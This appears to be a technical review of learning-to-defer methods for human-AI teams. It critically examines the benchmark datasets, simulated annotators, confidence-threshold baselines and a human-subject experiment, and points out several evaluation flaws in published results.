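Researchers who want to replay human answers usually take a public dataset in which several people labelled the same images or texts, and treat some of those labels as the human's answers. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues combined five such datasets into a benchmark for deferral. The table describes these five and Galaxy Zoo, which Wilder and colleagues had used earlier.

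| Dataset | Size | Who labelled it | How "the human" is made | Source of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 photographs, 10 classes | 2,571 paid online workers | Separate set of answers | Original CIFAR-10 label |
| ImageNet-16H | 1,200 photographs at each of 4 noise levels, 16 classes | 145 people | Separate set of answers | Original ImageNet label |
| COMPAS | About 1,000 defendants, 2 classes | People recruited online | Separate set of answers | Whether the defendant reoffended |
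| HateSpeech | About 25,000 tweets, 3 classes | Online workers | One random annotator | Consensus of the annotators |
| NIH chest X-rays | About 4,000 X-rays, 4 conditions | Radiologists | One random annotator | Consensus of the annotators |
| Galaxy Zoo | 14,000 images, 5 classes | Volunteers | One volunteer | Consensus of more than 30 volunteers |

CIFAR-10H adds new labels to the test images of CIFAR-10. ImageNet-16H consists of the noisy photographs for which Steyvers and colleagues collected answers. COMPAS is named after a risk-scoring tool that some US courts use, but its human answers are people's own predictions about defendants.

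### When the annotator's own vote counts

When Mozannar and colleagues set out the deferral problem, they describe a sound arrangement for X-rays, in which three or more radiologists agree on the correct label and the human is another radiologist who took no part in choosing it. In their tweet and X-ray datasets, however, the correct label is a consensus of the annotators and the human's answer is drawn at random from those same annotators, so the human may have helped to decide what counts as correct.

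Suppose three people label each tweet as hateful or not, and each is independently right 80% of the time. All three agree on 52% of tweets, so each member matches the majority vote on those. On the other 48%, a randomly chosen member matches it two times in three. The benchmark would therefore score this person at 84%, which is 4 points too high. A fourth person with the same skill would score only 74% against the same vote, because the vote is wrong on about 10% of tweets. Leaving the scored annotator out of a small panel therefore replaces an overestimate of their accuracy with an underestimate.

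The distortion is worse on ambiguous tweets. If all three annotators are guessing, the chosen annotator still matches the majority 75% of the time, while a model can match it only 50% of the time. A rejector that learns to recognize such tweets will send them to the human and appear to gain 25 points on them. If they make up a tenth of the dataset, system accuracy rises by 2.5 points even though nobody knows the answers. Team training could exploit the same flaw by teaching the model to neglect these tweets.

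Large panels mostly avoid the problem. If 31 people guess at random between two answers, each matches the majority about 57% of the time, so Galaxy Zoo is much less affected than a dataset with three labels per case. The X-ray data may be more affected. On two of the four conditions, no method in the benchmark did better than the radiologist alone, and this may be partly because the radiologist's own label helped form the consensus.

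### One human made from many people

Even when a dataset's correct labels come from a source other than its annotators, "the human" can still be a composite of many people. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) reports that CIFAR-10H has an average of 51 labels per image from 2,571 workers, which is about 200 images per worker, or 2% of the set. The 145 people who labelled ImageNet-16H also gave about 200 answers each, out of 4,800 noisy images. A researcher who needs one human answer for every image has to combine answers from many people, so "the human" changes from one image to the next.

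Mixing different people's labels can hide strengths that a team could use. Suppose Ann is right on 95% of cats and 65% of dogs, Ben is right on 65% of cats and 95% of dogs, and a model is right on 85% of each. If cats and dogs are equally common, the model and either person can reach 90% together by having that person label the animal they are better at. But a label drawn at random from Ann or Ben is right on only 80% of each animal, so the best choice is to leave every image to the model, and accuracy stays at 85%. The benchmark would show no gain from routing, although either person could form a team with the model that gains 5 points.

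The random draw is a fair model of some workplaces. If a moderation system sends each post to whichever reviewer is free, the rejector can use only what reviewers have in common, such as finding the same posts difficult. But such a benchmark provides little evidence about a model trained for one particular radiologist.

Using a single draw also discards information about how likely people are to be right. Fifty-one answers to a photograph give a good estimate of that probability, whereas one answer shows only whether one person was right. This affects how methods compare. Differentiable triage, one of the methods in the benchmark, trains the model only on cases where the model's loss is lower than the human's. It was designed to use the probability of each human answer, and Mozannar and colleagues attribute its poor results to their having only single answers.

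It is hard to tell how much individual workers differ. Pitawela and colleagues looked for groups of workers who made similar mistakes in CIFAR-10N, which has three labels for each CIFAR-10 training image. They measured the separation between groups with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are completely distinct. The score was 0.01 for the real workers and 0.34 for simulated workers with three built-in patterns of confusion.

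This is weak evidence that workers are interchangeable. The comparison used 20 labels per class from each worker, and these workers were right about 84% of the time, so each made roughly 33 mistakes spread over 90 possible confusions between classes. With so few mistakes per confusion, the comparison could easily miss workers' real habits. The system was also more accurate with two groups (98.9%) than with one (91.8%), which suggests that the groups captured some real difference between workers, although the test users were simulated.

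### Photographs that nearly everyone recognizes

A randomly chosen CIFAR-10H worker is right about 95% of the time, which leaves little for a team to gain. The fully tuned network that Mozannar and Sontag mention is right on 96.2% of CIFAR-10. Even if its mistakes were independent of the worker's, the team could gain at most 3.6 points over the network alone. With an error consistency κ of 0.3, the maximum would be about 2.3 points. If the model were 99% accurate, the team could gain at most 1 point.

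All seven methods that Mozannar and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10H scored between 94.9% and 96.9%, so their ranking depends on a few images in every hundred. ImageNet-16H distorts its photographs with noise, which leaves more room for the methods to differ. The same methods ranged from 89.8% to 91.2% at the lowest noise level and from 60.4% to 75.6% at the highest. People seldom meet this kind of difficulty outside a laboratory, and a model that does well on noisy photographs may not do well on ordinary hard cases.

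Harder cases don't always leave more room for improvement. On COMPAS, every method scored between 66.2% and 68.2%. The correct label depends on what a defendant did later, which a short description may not reveal, so people and models may both be unable to avoid many of the remaining errors.

The workers who labelled CIFAR-10H saw the same photographs as the model, so the dataset can't measure the value of information that only the human has.

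### Real annotators with generated answers

Each worker labelled so few images that researchers who want to treat workers as individuals have to fill in the missing labels. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) drew 5, 10 or 20 workers at random from those who had labelled at least 200 CIFAR-10H images. They filled in an answer from smoothed class frequencies for every image that a chosen worker had not labelled.

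A worker who labelled 200 of the 10,000 images supplied 2% of the answers attributed to them, and the procedure generated the rest. The test set had 2,000 images, so it would contain about 40 real answers from such a worker.

Presumably the generated answers depend on the image's correct class, because answers that followed only the overall frequencies of the ten classes would be right about 10% of the time, and the workers in this experiment appear to be right about 95% of the time. If so, when a worker mistakes one cat in twenty for a dog, the simulated version of that worker will mislabel cats at random instead of the blurred ones that caused the real worker's mistakes. The simulated worker is then close to a synthetic expert. Montreuil and colleagues present the experiment as confirming, with real human annotators, faults they had found in simulations, but most of the answers are themselves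 simulated.

Pitawela and colleagues went further and generated all of their test users' answers. They estimated how often each worker gives each answer to each class, then drew new answers at those rates. Their system combines the user's answer with the model's on every image, so it is not a deferral system. With users based on CIFAR-10H, it raised average accuracy from 94.0% to 99.3%.

The way the users' answers were generated makes much of that gain possible. The answers were drawn at fixed rates for each class, regardless of how difficult an image was, so they can hardly share the model's mistakes on difficult images. The model alone was right on about 97.1% of images, and the model and the user were both wrong on only 0.22%, close to the 0.17% expected if their errors were fully independent. If their errors overlapped at a κ of 0.3, which is within the range Li and colleagues measured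 for people and vision models, both would be wrong on about 1.5% of images. Choosing perfectly between the two answers would then give only 98.5% accuracy, less than the system achieved with generated users.

Other researchers use even less data from real people. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, simulate experts whose accuracy changes over a session as it did for some CIFAR-10H workers. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, use real news articles and call the dataset "real-world", but their three experts are formulas. Initially, each expert is always right on two of the four topics and guesses on the others.

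### High scores from deferring everything

The CIFAR-10H experiment by Montreuil and colleagues shows that system accuracy alone can be misleading. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10, froze it, and used each method to train only a final linear layer on 6,000 images. The table gives averages over five random draws of five workers. The joint loss of Mao and colleagues and the two older surrogates were described earlier.

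| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no deferral | 88.9% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Joint loss (Mao and colleagues) | 95.0% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Cross-entropy surrogate | 95.3% | 25% | 88.9% |
| One-vs-all surrogate | 95.9% | 38% | 88.9% |
| Separate heads (Montreuil and colleagues) | 96.0% | 52% | 89.2% |

The system trained with the joint loss reached 95.0% accuracy, 6.1 points higher than the standard model. It deferred every image to the workers, so that accuracy is entirely theirs. Its own model was barely better than guessing among ten classes. With 20 workers, another method, the asymmetric softmax, reached 94.9% while deferring all but 0.2% of images. Its model was right 47% of the time on average, with large differences between draws.

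The loss itself helps to explain the collapse. With the scores turned into shares that add up to 1, it is

1 − (share for the correct class + shares for all the workers who are right)

If the shares for deferring already add up to 95% on an image that all the workers get right, the loss is at most 0.05, and improving the model can hardly lower it. The gradient for the correct class is also proportional to that class's share, so it is almost zero when the share is tiny. The collapse isn't inevitable, since Mao and colleagues reported 39% coverage on CIFAR-10 in their tests with synthetic experts. Different training settings might have prevented it here.

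The workers' skill hides this failure on CIFAR-10H, but it is obvious when the experts are weak. In another experiment, Montreuil and colleagues used ordinary CIFAR-10 with eight synthetic experts who were each right about 70% of the time. The system trained with the joint loss again deferred everything, but it now scored 70.3%, compared with 91.0% for the standard model.

A reader can catch the problem by checking coverage and the accuracy of the humans working alone. The CIFAR-10H results include a row for the standard model but none for the workers, so their accuracy has to be taken from the collapsed system. The best method beats the standard model by 7.1 points but the workers alone by only 1.0 point.

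Some methods also consult workers less often, a benefit that coverage measures and system accuracy does not. The best method consults a worker on 48 of every hundred images, while the collapsed system does so on all of them. If the loss from a consultation is more than about 6% of the loss from a mistake, the standard model working alone has a lower total loss than the system that defers everything. The best method keeps its advantage over the standard model until that figure reaches about 15%. It is only 0.1 points more accurate than the one-vs-all surrogate, but it consults a worker on 14 fewer images per hundred.

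None of this is evidence of a training gain. The best method trains its classifier with the ordinary classification loss and, for each worker, trains a separate predictor of the probability that the worker will be right. It defers when the highest of these probabilities exceeds the classifier's confidence in its own answer. The classifier and the predictors share only the frozen network, so the workers' answers can't change the classifier. The method is therefore standard training with a learned rejector, and its 1.0-point gain over the workers comes from routing.

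Even that gain depends on a weak model. On CIFAR-10, the fully tuned network alone reaches 96.2% accuracy, slightly more than the best team's 96.0%.

The chest X-ray results in the benchmark of Mozannar and colleagues should be checked the same way. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), four of the seven methods scored exactly 97.8%. Four separately trained systems are unlikely to tie unless they follow the same simple policy, most likely deferring every X-ray to the radiologist. On the two conditions where no method beat the radiologist, Mozannar and colleagues say their own method deferred to the human.

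### Labels from professionals

If a few professionals each label every case in a dataset, researchers don't have to combine annotators. The Chaoyang pathology dataset comes close: three experts labelled each of its 4,021 training images, using four classes. Pitawela and colleagues found a silhouette score of 0.99 for these experts, so their labelling patterns were easy to tell apart.

The experts also differed greatly in measured accuracy. One scored 99.6% alone and 99.3% with the system, while the other two averaged 85.8% alone and 98.8% with it. But the reference labels may favour the first expert. Pitawela and colleagues estimated the correct training labels with Crowdlab, which combines the annotators' labels with a classifier's predictions and gives more weight to the sources it estimates to be more reliable. If they measured the experts against these estimates, an expert whose labels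 received more weight will look accurate partly because those labels helped determine the reference labels. Including the classifier's predictions could also make the estimated labels easier for another model to predict.

The test users were again generated from each expert's error rates by class, so the test did not directly use the professionals' answers to particular slides. This method scatters an expert's errors over all the slides of a class. In the lymph-node data, joint training specialized on a small group of difficult slides, which this method would have hidden.

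## Does a tuned confidence threshold do as well?

On recorded human answers, a standard model with a simple rule for deferring does about as well as a model trained for the team. Across nine tasks with real labels, Mozannar and colleagues' best team-trained method beat both simple rules on four, tied on one and did worse on four.

### Deferring with a finished model

As before, p_m(x) and p_h(x) are the chances that the model and the human are wrong on input x, and c is the fee for consulting the human, measured against the loss from a mistake. If the model is fixed, the best rule is to defer when

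p_m(x) − p_h(x) > c

The developer knows neither probability. The rules that leave the model alone differ in how they estimate them.

A confidence threshold uses the probability that the model gives to its own answer, written conf(x) here. The system defers when

conf(x) < t

This rule treats 1 − conf(x) as the model's chance of error and assumes that the human is equally good at every kind of case. If the human errs on 10% of each kind and the fee is 0.05, the best threshold for a calibrated model is 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85. The rule needs no human answers for training. To tune t, a developer tries many values on a modest set of validation cases with human answers and keeps the one with the highest system accuracy.

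Confidence comparison adds a second model, which estimates the probability a(x) that the human will be right. The system defers when

conf(x) < a(x) − c

The second model needs a recorded human answer for every case it learns from. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved a limit on how far this rule can fall short of the best possible team:

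shortfall ≤ (1 + c) × (average error in the class probabilities) + 2 × (average error in a(x))

The error in the class probabilities is the sum of each probability's distance from its true value. If both estimates were perfect, no team-trained model could beat the rule. But the limit is loose, since with no fee and average errors of 0.04 and 0.02, it still allows a shortfall of 8 points.

The most flexible option is to fit a rejector to the finished model's mistakes. Narasimhan and colleagues train a score r(x) and defer when it is positive. With a logarithmic penalty, the loss on each case is

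[m ≠ y] × log(1 + exp(−r)) + ([h ≠ y] + c) × log(1 + exp(r))

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A mistake by the model pushes the score up, while a mistake by the human, or a fee, pushes it down. The ideal score is log( p_m(x) / (p_h(x) + c) ), which is positive exactly when the best rule would defer. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies small models that pass difficult cases to larger ones, describes a similar method. It predicts the difference [h = y] − [m = y], which is 1 when only the second decider is right and −1 when only the first is. Either method needs human answers on cases that the model didn't train on, because a model usually makes fewer mistakes on its own training cases than on new ones.

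Narasimhan and colleagues developed their rejector because joint training can go wrong when consulting the human has a fee. With L classes, the cross-entropy surrogate then has an ideal share for class i of

(P(i) + c) / (1 + L × c)

on inputs that the expert always gets wrong, where P(i) is the probability that class i is correct. With 100 classes and a fee of 0.1, a class that is certainly correct should receive a share of only 10%, and every other class 0.9%. With no fee, the correct class would receive 100%. The narrower margin is harder to learn from a finite sample, and in a test on CIFAR-100 the model's accuracy fell even on its own training images as the fee rose. A threshold can therefore beat a team-trained model simply because the team loss trains badly.

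To fix this, they train the network without the fee and add it only when fitting the rejector. They still train that network with a deferral loss, so the full procedure isn't standard training, but the same rejector can be fitted to any standard model.

### Nine tasks with recorded answers

The table gives system accuracy on the tasks with real labels. The second column shows the highest-scoring of five team-trained methods, and the last column shows its lead over the better of the two simple rules.

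| Task | Best team-trained method | Confidence threshold | Confidence comparison | Lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.2% (one-vs-all) | 67.8% | 67.7% | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.9% (realizable) | 96.6% | 96.8% | +0.1 |
| HateSpeech | 92.4% (realizable) | 92.6% | 92.1% | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.2% (realizable) | 91.0% | 90.8% | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 87.2% (cross-entropy, one-vs-all) | 87.5% | 86.8% | −0.3 |
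| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.2% (realizable) | 80.9% | 79.2% | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.5% (realizable) | 75.6% | 74.3% | −0.1 |
| X-rays, pneumothorax | 97.8% (three methods) | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.0 |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3% (realizable) | 89.9% | 90.5% | +0.8 |

The average lead is 0.02 points. Mozannar and colleagues ran every method on five random splits of the data but reported no error bars for these scores. Each ImageNet-16H test set has only 240 images, so a lead of 0.2 points there amounts to about half an image per split.

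Even this comparison favors team training, because the second column shows the best of five methods, chosen after seeing the results, while a developer has to choose one in advance. The realizable surrogate, the new method, beats the threshold on four tasks and loses to it on five, with an average difference of −0.06 points. The older cross-entropy surrogate loses to the threshold on eight of the nine tasks.

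The choice of baseline makes a large difference on the noisiest ImageNet-16H images, where the realizable surrogate scores 4.8 points above the cross-entropy surrogate but 0.1 points below the tuned confidence threshold. A comparison limited to methods for learning to defer would leave out the second result.

The lead on COMPAS probably doesn't come from specialization, because the human's answers can't influence a linear classifier trained with the one-vs-all surrogate. The tie on pneumothorax is also uninformative, because the tied methods probably all deferred every X-ray to the human.

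That leaves airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) as the best candidate for a gain from training. Two of the weaker methods each scored 89.4% on it, which is probably the radiologist's own accuracy. If so, the threshold added 0.5 points to the radiologist's accuracy, confidence comparison added 1.1 and the realizable surrogate added 1.9. Retraining the model could account for at most 0.8 points, the surrogate's lead over confidence comparison.

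Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying confidence comparison first and say that it often outperforms the threshold. But in their results on real labels, the threshold scored higher on six of the nine tasks. Four of those six are ImageNet-16H tasks, where the threshold may have done better because there was little training data. Each noise level had 840 training images, labelled by many different people, which is not much data for fitting a model of the human, while the threshold method fits only one number.

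They also plotted accuracy against coverage. For each method, they sorted the test cases by how strongly the system favoured deferring and moved the cutoff through the list. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate coverage, so many teams did better than either member alone. The coverage at the peak varied by method.

The peak of a curve overstates what a developer could achieve, because finding it requires knowing the correct answers to the test cases. With 240 images, the peak is the best result from up to 241 cutoffs, so it partly reflects luck.

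### Which methods had a tuned cutoff?

Mozannar and colleagues trained every method with the same learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the training data), then kept the model from the epoch with the highest system accuracy on validation data. This slightly helps the simple rules, because it selects the version of the standard model that works best in the team without changing how the model trains.

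Beyond that, the tuning was unequal. The table lists what they describe for the main methods.

| Method | Weight inside the loss | Cutoff for deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable surrogate | Tuned between 0 and 1 | Tuned |
| Cross-entropy surrogate | Tuned over four values | No tuning described |
| One-vs-all surrogate | None | No tuning described |
| Confidence threshold | None | Tuned |
| Confidence comparison | None | No tuning described |

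The two methods with a tuned cutoff took first place on seven of the nine tasks. The exceptions were COMPAS and the probably meaningless tie on pneumothorax. Tuning would explain these results at least as well as a benefit from team training would, but they don't prove that tuning decided the ranking.

Tuning the threshold for only one of the models being compared can produce a gain that did not come from training. Suppose that on a fifth of cases a standard model has 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, while the human is right 90% of the time. Without tuning, the model would handle these cases because 0.95 is greater than 0.90. A developer could detect the overconfidence on validation data and subtract 0.1 from the model's confidence. The system would then defer these cases to the human, and the team's accuracy would rise by 2 points if no other decisions changed. A paper that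 tuned the threshold only for its own new loss would report those 2 points as an advantage of the loss.

Something like this may explain why confidence comparison did so much worse than the tuned threshold on CIFAR-K.

The realizable surrogate has another advantage because the weight inside its loss is tuned. Mozannar and colleagues note that when the weight on the team's result is small, their method behaves like a confidence threshold. Tuning can therefore produce something close to standard training wherever that works best on the validation data. Better results from the method are evidence for team training only if the chosen weight was well above zero.

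The most heavily tuned method still lost to the threshold on five tasks, and the small validation sets may have been the reason. They have about 100 defendants for COMPAS and 120 images for each noise level of ImageNet-16H. A search over weights and cutoffs on so few cases can easily pick a setting that does well only by chance.

### A rule with no training at all

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, September 2025) tested a method similar to a confidence threshold. The method uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the correct label, then uses labelled calibration cases to determine how probable a label must be to be included. If the set for a new case has exactly one label, the model answers. If it has several, the system defers to the expert who has been most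 accurate at telling those labels apart.

The method needs only a record of each expert's past answers and doesn't require training a network for deferral. Bary and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10H and on HAM10000, a collection of 10,000 skin-lesion photographs in seven classes. It used 1,500 answers per expert for CIFAR-10H and 840 for HAM10000, while the learned methods used 50,000 and 8,000. The table compares the conformal rule with the strongest learned method overall, a multi-expert surrogate that started from the same pretrained classifier. Accuracies are shown with standard deviations over five runs, and brackets show the percentage of cases deferred.

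| Data and network | Model alone | Learned deferral | Conformal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-18 | 91.68% | 99.62 ± 0.04% (100%) | 99.22 ± 0.21% (49%) |
| CIFAR-10H, VGG-11 | 91.35% | 99.63 ± 0.01% (100%) | 99.47 ± 0.12% (61%) |
| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet-161 | 93.15% | 99.61 ± 0.05% (100%) | 99.29 ± 0.04% (64%) |
| HAM10000, ResNet-18 | 81.15% | 89.15 ± 0.30% (15%) | 89.58 ± 0.87% (39%) |
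| HAM10000, VGG-11 | 81.69% | 90.16 ± 0.27% (12%) | 90.02 ± 0.52% (37%) |
| HAM10000, DenseNet-161 | 83.85% | 90.21 ± 0.38% (7%) | 90.82 ± 0.39% (32%) |

On CIFAR-10H, the learned method is 0.3 points more accurate on average, but it sends every image to a worker, so its accuracy comes entirely from choosing the right worker for each image. With ResNet-18, the conformal rule gets 0.4 fewer images right per hundred but consults a worker on 51 fewer. If a consultation is more than about 1% as bad as a mistake, the conformal rule gives the better team.

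The positions are reversed on the skin lesions. Accuracy is about the same, but the conformal rule defers two to five times as often as the learned method. Much of this difference comes from the classifier. The learned method's classifier was trained for 50 more epochs, which Bary and colleagues report made it 3.8 to 4.9 points more accurate on its own. With ResNet-18, the learned team beats the original model by 8.0 points, so roughly half of that lead could come from a better classifier rather than from deferral.

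Pretraining also mattered more than the choice between the two approaches. The same learned method scored 84.5% with ResNet-18 on the skin lesions when it started from random weights, 4.7 points less than with pretraining. The conformal rule and the pretrained method differ by less than half a point.

The paper's headline claim is that the conformal rule saves up to 91.3% of expert labels. To calculate this, Bary and colleagues estimated how many answers per expert the learned method would need on CIFAR-10H before it reliably beat the conformal rule. The lower estimate was 17,196 without pretraining and 11,407 with it. The 91.3% figure uses the estimate without pretraining. Compared with the stronger, pretrained version, the saving is about 87%.

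The experiment is weaker evidence about people than about algorithms. The skin-lesion experts are synthetic, and the CIFAR-10H answers used for training were generated from how often workers confused one class with another. The conformal rule assumes that an expert is equally good at all the images in a class, which is almost guaranteed when answers are generated this way. Bary and colleagues suggest from their results that differences in accuracy within a class may not matter much in practice. But the pathologists in the lymph-node data made most of their mistakes on a small group of slides, which is a reason to doubt this.

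### When a threshold must lose

A confidence threshold gives the human the cases the model is least certain about. These are the right cases to hand over if the human is equally good at all cases. The threshold can still work well enough if the human is somewhat worse at cases that are hard for the model, as long as the human is still the better choice for them.

The rule falls short when the human does badly on the same cases as the model. Suppose a model is unsure about a fifth of cases and right on 60% of them. The human is right 95% of the time on half of these uncertain cases, but only 50% on the other half. The model's confidence is the same on both halves, so a threshold must hand over all of them or none. Handing over all raises the team's accuracy by 2.5 points. A rule that could distinguish the halves would hand over only the first and gain 3.5 points, while consulting the human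 half as often.

If the human were right 50% of the time on all the uncertain cases, deferring them would make the team worse. The best threshold would then probably never defer, even if the human were more reliable than the model on some cases where the model was confident.

A better rejector can fix these failures only if the input helps predict where the human does well. Similarly, *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* argues that a fitted deferral rule in a cascade may reduce to a confidence threshold when the second model's outputs are hard to predict.

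*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, from May 2026, tests several rejectors under conditions of this kind. Its own method trains a score that should be high where the model does well and low where the expert does. If the only thing that counts is whether an answer is right, the loss on each case is

exp(−[m ≠ y] / γ) × (penalty for a low score) + exp(−[h ≠ y] / γ) × (penalty for a high score)

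At γ = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, a correct answer gets a weight of 1 and a wrong one about 0.14. A case that only the model gets right therefore raises the score about seven times as much as it lowers it. The experiments used graded versions of the loss that also account for the predicted probabilities. The system defers when the score falls below a cutoff, and a developer can change the deferral rate by moving the cutoff, without retraining.

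The loss is closely related to the simpler method of predicting the difference in correctness. With right-or-wrong losses, a squared penalty and γ close to zero, the ideal score is

(P(model right) − P(expert right)) / (P(model right) + P(expert right))

This score gives the same decisions as the plain difference when the cutoff is zero. At other cutoffs the decisions can differ, because the two measures can rank inputs differently. Suppose the model and the expert are right 90% and 95% of the time on one input, and 10% and 15% on another. Deferring either input gains 5 points, but the scores are −0.03 and −0.20, so a system that can defer only a limited number of inputs would defer the second first, even though there is no reason to prefer it if only accuracy matters.

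The "experts" in these tests were neural networks, usually larger than the model that deferred to them. The images came from CIFAR-100 and two medical collections, PathMNIST (tissue samples) and DermaMNIST (skin lesions). In some tests, ten classes contained wrong labels. In others, most classes had few examples, or the expert was trained on only a fifth of the examples outside its specialty.

On clean data, all the rejectors performed similarly. With a specialist expert on DermaMNIST, the confidence threshold did extremely badly, as expected from the argument above, because it sends uncertain images to the expert whether or not they fall within the expert's specialty. The density-ratio method came first or second in the corrupted settings. Predicting the difference in correctness came closest to it and did better in two of those settings, but failed badly with the specialist on PathMNIST.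 Fitted rejectors can use differences in skill that a threshold doesn't take into account, but they are less predictable.

All of these rejectors used the same fixed model, so the differences in their performance come from how they route cases between the model and the expert. When a threshold loses, a better rejector may be enough, without retraining the model. If a team-trained model beats a threshold when the expert is a specialist, that result alone doesn't show that the training was necessary.

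### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both approaches should use the same backbone (the main network that processes the input), with the same starting weights and the same amount of training. In the skin-lesion results, fifty extra epochs changed the classifier's accuracy by several times the difference between the two approaches.

The comparison is fairer if both approaches get all the data a developer would have and each uses what it can. Suppose that only 2,000 of 50,000 labelled images have a human answer. Restricting both approaches to those 2,000 would handicap standard training, which can also learn from the other 48,000. Any rejector fitted afterwards also needs some human answers set aside for it, and these should come from the same 2,000.

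Tuning should cover the cutoff as well as the loss settings. Every method can have a cutoff, including confidence comparison and the older surrogates, and choosing one on validation data takes almost no compute once the model is trained. If a new loss also has a weight to search over, the standard model should get a search of similar size, for example over its learning rate or confidence calibration.

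The two teams should also have the same coverage, or their scores should include the same stated penalty for each consultation. Otherwise, one team may be more accurate only because it uses more human time. A developer can use validation data to choose a cutoff that gives each method the target coverage, then report each method's actual coverage on the test cases.

Plotting team accuracy against coverage makes a gain from training easier to see. If both teams have the same human, their curves start at the same point at zero coverage, where the human decides every case. At full coverage, each curve shows the accuracy of the model alone, which may well be lower for the team-trained model. A training gain would appear between these two ends, wherever the team-trained curve is above the standard one.

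The most direct test would fit the same kind of rejector, tuned the same way, to a standard classifier and a team-trained one. The scores on the nine tasks don't include such a pair. Each team-trained classifier has its own way of deferring, so even the 0.8-point lead on airspace opacity could come from the rejector rather than the classifier's training.

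## What happened when people worked with models trained for the team?

When a model only advises, the person does the job of a rejector by deciding case by case whether to follow it. Giving similar people advice from either a standard model or a team-trained one keeps the rule for sharing out cases as equal as an experimenter can make it. Mahmood and colleagues ran this experiment with online workers in 2024. Workers with the team-trained model classified 75% of images correctly, compared with 68% for workers with the standard model, although the team-trained model was less accurate on its own, at 67% against 73%.

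### Objects and dogs

The images came from ten ImageNet classes. Five were objects that people recognize easily, such as churches and golf balls, and five were dog breeds that many people can't tell apart, such as Australian and Border terriers.

As in their simulation, Mahmood and colleagues assumed that people follow the model when their own confidence, C, is below a varying threshold. Write F(C) for the probability that the threshold is below C, in which case the person ignores the advice. The expected team loss on an image is

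F(C) × (loss from the person's answer) + (1 − F(C)) × (loss from the model's answer)

Training the model changes only the second term, so each training image should be weighted by 1 − F(C), the chance that the person will follow the advice. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this weight is 1 − C. Mahmood and colleagues used 1 − C in the live experiment without measuring anyone's threshold. In their simulations, this weight had improved team accuracy for most of the threshold patterns they tried.

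To estimate C, they ran a pilot in which 206 workers classified 500 training images without a model, giving about nine answers per image. They measured an image's confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one, then trained a second network to predict this share for the other training images. An image's weight is about 0.44 if five of nine workers agree and zero if all nine agree. Agreement is an imperfect measure of confidence, since nine people can pick the same breed while each is unsure.

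The main experiment had 130 workers who passed its attention checks. Each classified 18 images with advice from one of the two models, for a total of 2,340 answers. The figures for people working alone come from the pilot, which used different workers and different images.

| Images | People alone | Standard model alone | Team-trained model alone | People with standard model | People with team-trained model |
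|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The team-trained model specialized as intended. It was 10 points more accurate than the standard model on dogs and 23 points less accurate on objects. Its bad advice on objects doesn't seem to have hurt the workers, apparently because they ignored it when they could see the answer for themselves. If workers were equally likely to follow right and wrong advice on dogs, the accuracies imply that they followed the standard model on about 60% of dogs and the team-trained model on about 72%.

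The trust model of Amin and colleagues, which bases reliance on how often the person and the model agree, would predict a smaller gain than the 9 points the workers achieved. If errors on objects were independent, workers would have agreed with the standard model on about 74% of objects and with the team-trained model on about 55%. Applying those rates to the dogs gives a team accuracy of 57% with the standard model and 60% with the team-trained model, a gain of 3 points. Eighteen images may be too few for people to lose trust in a model, so the effect could still appear in longer use.

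### The cost of stopping early

Mahmood and colleagues stopped training each model when it reached 65% accuracy, about the same as people in the pilot, because a fully trained network would have been so accurate that people could add little. A developer who wanted these images classified correctly would finish the training and probably wouldn't need the workers.

A partly trained network is also an odd substitute for a model that has reached its limit. Many real models stay weak because data are scarce or the task is hard, but this network could have learned all ten classes, and the weights mainly affected which ones it learned first. With more training, the standard model would have caught up on dogs and the team-trained one on objects, and much of the difference might have disappeared. Mahmood and colleagues report that the team-trained model still did better in simulations with other target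 accuracies, though the size of the gain varied.

Even with unfinished models, the best team beat the standard model alone by only 2 points. Retraining gained 7 points, but 5 of those made up for what was lost when people overruled the standard model or failed to use its advice.

A fixed division of labour would have done better than leaving the choice to the workers. If people classified the objects and the model classified the dogs, the accuracies in the table imply that the team would score 73% with the standard model and 78% with the team-trained one, a training gain of 5 points. But using the standard model for objects and the team-trained model for dogs would also give 78%, without any people. A network can easily tell a golf ball from a dog, so a developer could build either system.

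The choice of images favoured team training too. People's accuracy differed by 40 points between two easily distinguished groups of images, which made it easy to learn where they needed help. The standard model also had the same strengths and weaknesses as people, and Mahmood and colleagues had found the largest gains under that condition in their simulation. In a task where people's mistakes are scattered, there would be much less of a pattern for the same weighting to use.

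Each group of workers saw advice from a single trained network. Retraining from a different random start would produce a network with somewhat different mistakes, and the mistakes may vary more between runs when the networks aren't fully trained. Recruiting more workers would compare these two networks more precisely, but comparing the two training methods requires several networks trained with each.

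### Did people really do better on objects?

Mahmood and colleagues describe the rise from 82% to 86% on objects as insignificant in their text but mark it as significant at p < 0.001 in their table. The text is more plausible. There were 1,144 answers for objects, and if they were independent and evenly split between the two groups, a 4-point difference would have a p-value of about 0.06. With rounding, the actual difference could be almost 5 points, but the p-value would still be about 0.02, well above 0.001.

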